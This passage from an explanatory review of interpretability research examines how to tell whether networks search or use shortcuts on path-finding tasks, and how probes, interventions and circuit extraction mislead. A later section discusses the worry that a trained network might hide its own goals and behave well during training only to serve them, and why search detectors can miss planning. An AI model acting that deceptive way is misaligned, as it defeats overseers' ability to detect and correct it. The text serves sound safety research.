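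The narrow definition separates mechanisms that are almost the same. Matrix powering and path merging both join sets of reachable nodes, and they differ mainly in whether they look up a goal at the end. A user who reads a single entry from matrix powering's finished table of connections adds a goal test without changing the network's weights.

Backward chaining is a standard method of automated reasoning, but in a tree it meets neither definition of search, because each node has at most one parent and the method never has more than one candidate. It could meet them in a graph where nodes have several parents. Whether a network counts as searching therefore depends on the task as well as on the network.

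To predict what a network will do, it is more useful to ask where it gets its information about distant nodes. A network that merges paths computes this information from the edges in the prompt, while one that has memorised reachability uses what it learned in training. If someone deletes an edge from the prompt, the first should find another route, but the second may keep using the missing edge.

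### How each kind of test can go wrong

Researchers commonly use five kinds of test to check whether a network uses one of these mechanisms. Each can give both false positives and false negatives.

| Test | How it can find a mechanism that is absent | How it can miss one that is present |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour just past a predicted limit | long distances are rare in training, so other mechanisms may fail there too | a fallback gives right answers past the limit |
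| Linear probe | the network contains the information but doesn't use it | the network stores the information in a nonlinear form |
| Intervention | the change opens a route to the output that the network doesn't normally use | another component makes up for the damage |
| Comparison with an untrained network | the trained network solves the task in some other way | the untrained network also scores well, because it passes on much of its input |
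| Agreement with an extracted algorithm | several algorithms give the same answers on the tested inputs | the network carries out the algorithm with errors |

Tests of a predicted limit have come close to producing both kinds of error. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues had fallbacks for paths that its backward chaining couldn't cover. One of Saparov and colleagues' networks stopped just short of the distance that maximal path merging would reach. Someone who tested only that limit would have rejected path merging, but the internal analysis found that the network used it.

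If a network and an algorithm extracted from it have only similar accuracy in common, as with Spectral Line Navigation, that is weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The signatures that Li and colleagues derived for permutation algorithms are a stricter test, because each one predicts the effect of a particular change inside the network.

### A shortcut that a large test did not reveal

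A behavioural test can separate two mechanisms only on inputs where they give different answers. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a large out-of-distribution test apparently contained too few such inputs.

One study used a graph neural network, which keeps a vector for each node and updates it in every layer from the vectors of neighbouring nodes. The network had to learn two tasks at once: estimating each node's distance from a source node, in a graph whose edges have different lengths, and predicting whether the node can be reached from the source.

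The textbook method for distances is the Bellman–Ford algorithm. The source starts at distance 0 and all other nodes at a very large number, here 1,000. Each round then updates every node $v$ by

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u} \{d_u + w_{u,v}\},$$

where $u$ runs over the neighbours of $v$ and $w_{u,v}$ is the length of the edge. A node with one neighbour at distance 3 along an edge of length 4, and another at distance 5 along an edge of length 1, gets the smaller of 7 and 6. For reachability, the textbook method is breadth-first search, and the network received a separate input for it that marked the source with a 1 and every other node with a 0.

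The network had two layers, enough for two rounds. He and colleagues trained it on a few graphs of at most six nodes and tested it on hundreds of random graphs of up to 200 nodes, and on trees that added more unreachable nodes. It answered the reachability question with 100% accuracy.

They then estimated how much each connection between neurons contributes to the output and assembled the most important ones into a circuit, a part of the network that can run on its own. It contained 11 of the 18,432 connections and was almost identical to the circuit for distances. The reachability output was

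$$-0.2927\,h + 2.6463,$$

where $h$ is the neuron that represents the distance. The network had not learned a separate breadth-first search. It answered "reachable" whenever the distance estimate was small enough.

If a positive output means "reachable", the cutoff is at $h \approx 9.04$. Nodes that the source can't reach keep a huge distance estimate, so the rule works as long as real distances stay below the cutoff. If $h$ were exactly the distance, a node two steps away along edges of length 5 would be at distance 10, and the network would classify it as unreachable. The neuron's scale may differ, but sufficiently long edges should produce the same mistake. The test graphs were much larger than the training graphs, which is a demanding change but wouldn't expose this shortcut.

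A linear probe would not have helped either. The output is a linear function of one neuron, so a probe for reachability could succeed at that layer. A researcher might then have mistaken that success for evidence of breadth-first search.

The evidence for the circuit is fairly strong because He and colleagues tested both the circuit alone and the network without it. The circuit alone gave the right reachability answer 98.3% of the time, and removing it cut the network's accuracy to 82.0%, the score for calling every node reachable. The result doesn't transfer directly to transformers, though, because the layers of a graph neural network pass information along the edges without having to learn to.

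A circuit can also be faithful to a network that performs its task badly. He and colleagues trained another network on seven graph algorithms and extracted small circuits that reproduced much of its behaviour, although the network's test accuracy on depth-first search was only 36%. Calling such a circuit "the depth-first search circuit" would identify the task it was trained on, but the network might be computing something quite different.

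### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run so many statistical comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results for neural networks. In one demonstration, a simple probe on the activations of a language model with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive or negative.

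An untrained transformer has learned nothing about graphs, but its activations still depend on the edges in its prompt, and a flexible enough probe might use them to predict which nodes are connected. The probe's accuracy on a trained network is therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned unless it is clearly higher than on an untrained one.

The paper calls this comparison a low bar and suggests others, such as resetting only one block of a network or using a checkpoint from partway through training. For a claim about search, the most informative control would be a network that solves the task by a different, known method. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used such a control to study another question. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, damaged components to confirm that the rules relied on different parts of the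 network, and checked that their method detected the difference. Researchers could similarly test a detector for path merging by running it on networks that have memorised a reachability table.

### Interventions that prove too much

Interventions seem safer than probes because they change what the network does. Many of them are based on causal abstraction, a formal framework in which a network implements an algorithm if changing the network's activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. In path merging, the variable might be the set of nodes reachable from node 5. The researcher replaces the activations for this set with those from another graph and checks whether the answer changes as it would in the algorithm.

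A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates, a few of which should represent the variable. They swap the values of those few coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Any network then implements any algorithm for the task, provided that five assumptions hold:

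- there are at most countably many inputs;
- every layer preserves all information about the input;
- every layer can lead to every output;
- the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, this is because the map can carry out the algorithm itself. If the activations still determine the input, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute the variable's value, and produce activations that lead to the required output.

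The experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people and says that one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Sutter and colleagues aligned an algorithm for this task with Pythia language models that had random weights and so couldn't solve it. With a nonlinear map, the interventions had the predicted effect 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to 100% only for a fully trained model.

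The assumption about the order of steps still helps support claims about depth. Twenty successive steps don't fit into six layers, so the theorem can't be used to interpret a six-layer network as chaining backward 20 times. But the assumption doesn't help distinguish between two algorithms that both fit, such as merging forward from the start and merging backward from the goal.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but requires more of an explanation. On its view, a network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but only some of them help predict what the network will do in new cases. The paper compares this to a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces are alike in the same way. If the child is using a general rule, it should also work for arrows. A map fitted to one set of inputs, with no connection to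 how the network works, is unlikely to pass such a test.

The reply suits search claims because the algorithms make different predictions about longer paths and other kinds of graph. A researcher could fit the map on short paths, then use the same map to test the interventions on longer ones. Sutter and colleagues also note that their theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

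Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but these can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that no competent language model should have, namely that sentences about a man take "is" and sentences about a woman take "are". They found a nearly standard linear map under which interventions on the subject's gender changed the verb as this rule predicts.

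The map had joined two directions in the activations that the model doesn't normally connect. One distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects, and the other pushes the model towards singular or plural verbs. The intervention used the difference along one direction to move the activations along the other.

The same thing happened with a more plausible rule. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might separately represent the carry from the units digits. Sutter and colleagues found coordinates that seemed to represent this carry. Inserting their values from a sum without a carry tended to change the answer from 91 to 81, as expected. But removing the coordinates lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model barely needed them. This is strong evidence that the apparent mechanism was false, though not proof, because a model can sometimes make up for a missing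 component.

Researchers could misread a path-finding network in the same way. One direction in its activations might distinguish graphs by the branch that contains the goal, and another might raise the score of a particular next node. A swap that used a map combining the two directions could change the route, even if the network had chosen the branch by some other means. Removing the supposed mechanism is therefore a useful second test after a successful swap.

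### Is there only one correct explanation?

Even a network with a few neurons can have thousands of explanations that pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. There are several ways to do this, including

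$$(x \lor y) \land \lnot(x \land y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (x \land \lnot y) \lor (y \land \lnot x),$$

where $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". If both bits are 1, the two intermediate results of the first formula are both 1, and those of the second are both 0. One might expect the activations to show which formula the network uses.

Méloux and colleagues examined a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 different parts of it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each part could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' variables under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

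The median number of explanations that started from a part of the network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one, and choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out an explanation either.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few inputs on which an explanation could fail. Networks trained on several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A path-finding network has to work on an enormous number of graphs, so its task may rule out many more explanations. But it also has far more components, which may allow more explanations, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

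Different circuits may also be versions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt, using common tokens for some circuits and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared gave at least 99% of the performance. The differences came mostly from the extraction method, which selected among interchangeable connections.

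This reply weakens the argument based on the number of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which measures how often conclusions change when researchers make different but defensible choices, calls interchangeable circuits the strongest objection to its own design. The reply does less to address the other half of the problem, which is that the same XOR circuit also had hundreds of interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) also proves that circuits with little overlap can all be faithful to the same task.

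How often alternative explanations occur may depend on the model's confidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

Some ambiguity is unavoidable because whether two mechanisms count as the same depends on the level of detail at which they are described. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that two interpretations can be compared meaningfully only at a fixed level. At a coarse level, path merging and memorised reachability are both ways of choosing a neighbour that leads to the goal. At a finer level, they differ because only path merging reads the graph from the prompt. A claim that a network searches should therefore state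 the level at which it applies.

Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest that an explanation may not always need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get the same predictions. Different explanations of a path-finding network would likewise be harmless if they gave the same predictions for longer paths and unfamiliar graphs, but they become a problem when their predictions differ on a case nobody has tested.

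Training can also reduce the number of plausible explanations for how a network works. When He and colleagues trained a network on distances alone and penalised large weights, three of their four scoring methods found the same circuit of ten connections, which theory had predicted. Early in training, the network already gave good answers but used a much larger circuit. Networks trained to be sparse may therefore be easier to explain than ordinary ones with the same accuracy.

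### Does an inference algorithm rule out hidden goals?

The difference between search and shortcut also matters for arguments about goals. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because it doesn't search. They worry that training might produce a network that is an optimiser with its own objective, and that it might behave well during training only because this serves that objective.

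*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

These ideas suggest a way to argue that a network lacks goals, based on how it computes its answers. If hidden planning requires an internal search over plans, and researchers can show that the network uses a known inference algorithm instead, then that algorithm explains the answers without a hidden planner, which would be evidence that there isn't one.

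How strong this evidence is depends on how likely researchers would be to find the same algorithm in a network that does plan:

$$\frac{P(\text{planner} \mid \text{found})}{P(\text{no planner} \mid \text{found})} = \frac{P(\text{found} \mid \text{planner})}{P(\text{found} \mid \text{no planner})} \times \frac{P(\text{planner})}{P(\text{no planner})}.$$

A planner also needs to make inferences, because it can't choose between actions without some idea of where they lead. Path merging can answer a question about a map, but it can also be the main component of a system that plans routes. Suppose researchers would find path merging with probability 0.9 in a network without a planner and 0.8 in a network with one. If they initially thought there was a 20% chance of a planner, finding path merging would lower this only to about 18%.

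The evidence would be much stronger if the algorithm accounted for everything the network does, but it rarely does. In He and colleagues' small graph network, the circuit was slightly less accurate than the whole network, so other connections also mattered somewhat. A large language model performs many tasks, and finding the circuit for one reveals little about how the model performs the others. A mechanism that becomes active only on rare inputs would also not affect an average over ordinary inputs.

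Goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a search. The taxi model that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks usually reached its destination even without a consistent map, and the memorised table in *ALPINE* also steers towards a goal. Neither would clearly count as an optimiser under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues. If the worry is about the outcomes a system produces, showing that it doesn't search rules out only one way it could produce them.

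The lack of a search may still affect how robust the behaviour is. A system that could search an accurate map would find a new route after a wrong turn, but the taxi models' ability to recover depended heavily on the routes they were trained on.

A detector may also be designed for the wrong kind of search. One that looks for a current node, a list of visited nodes and one candidate after another will find nothing in a network that merges paths, because all nodes extend their sets at the same time. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that a chess network represents moves it is likely to make later in the game, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans by something like a parallel search from both ends. A negative result is therefore evidence against only the kinds of search that the detector has found in networks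 known to contain them.

The argument works best for a narrow system whose whole computation researchers can reconstruct and whose outputs nobody uses to choose actions. For a general model, finding one inference algorithm is mainly evidence about how the model performs one task.

### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on small networks can prove that a mechanism is possible. A six-layer transformer can learn to merge paths, so a shallow network could be searching even when the goal is more steps away than the network has layers. A larger model with the same kind of layers has at least as much capacity for this method.

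Experiments on small path-finding networks reveal little about which mechanism a large model uses. Li and colleagues found that the order of the training data could determine which of two algorithms a network learned for the same permutations. Language models also differ from the small networks in their data, size and number of tasks, so there is little reason to expect them to use the same mechanism.

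The warnings about methods have more direct support in larger models. Researchers found the misleading carry coordinates in a model with 8 billion parameters and the interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion. They traced backward chaining and path merging in far smaller networks.

One reason for this difference is the amount of computation required. For an input of 1,000 tokens, Saparov and colleagues' method would have to test about a billion attention weights in a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

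Researchers can still use mechanisms found in small networks to decide what to test in larger ones. If a language model merges paths, deleting an edge from the prompt should change the sets stored at every node that depended on that edge, and inserting the old sets should bring back the old route.
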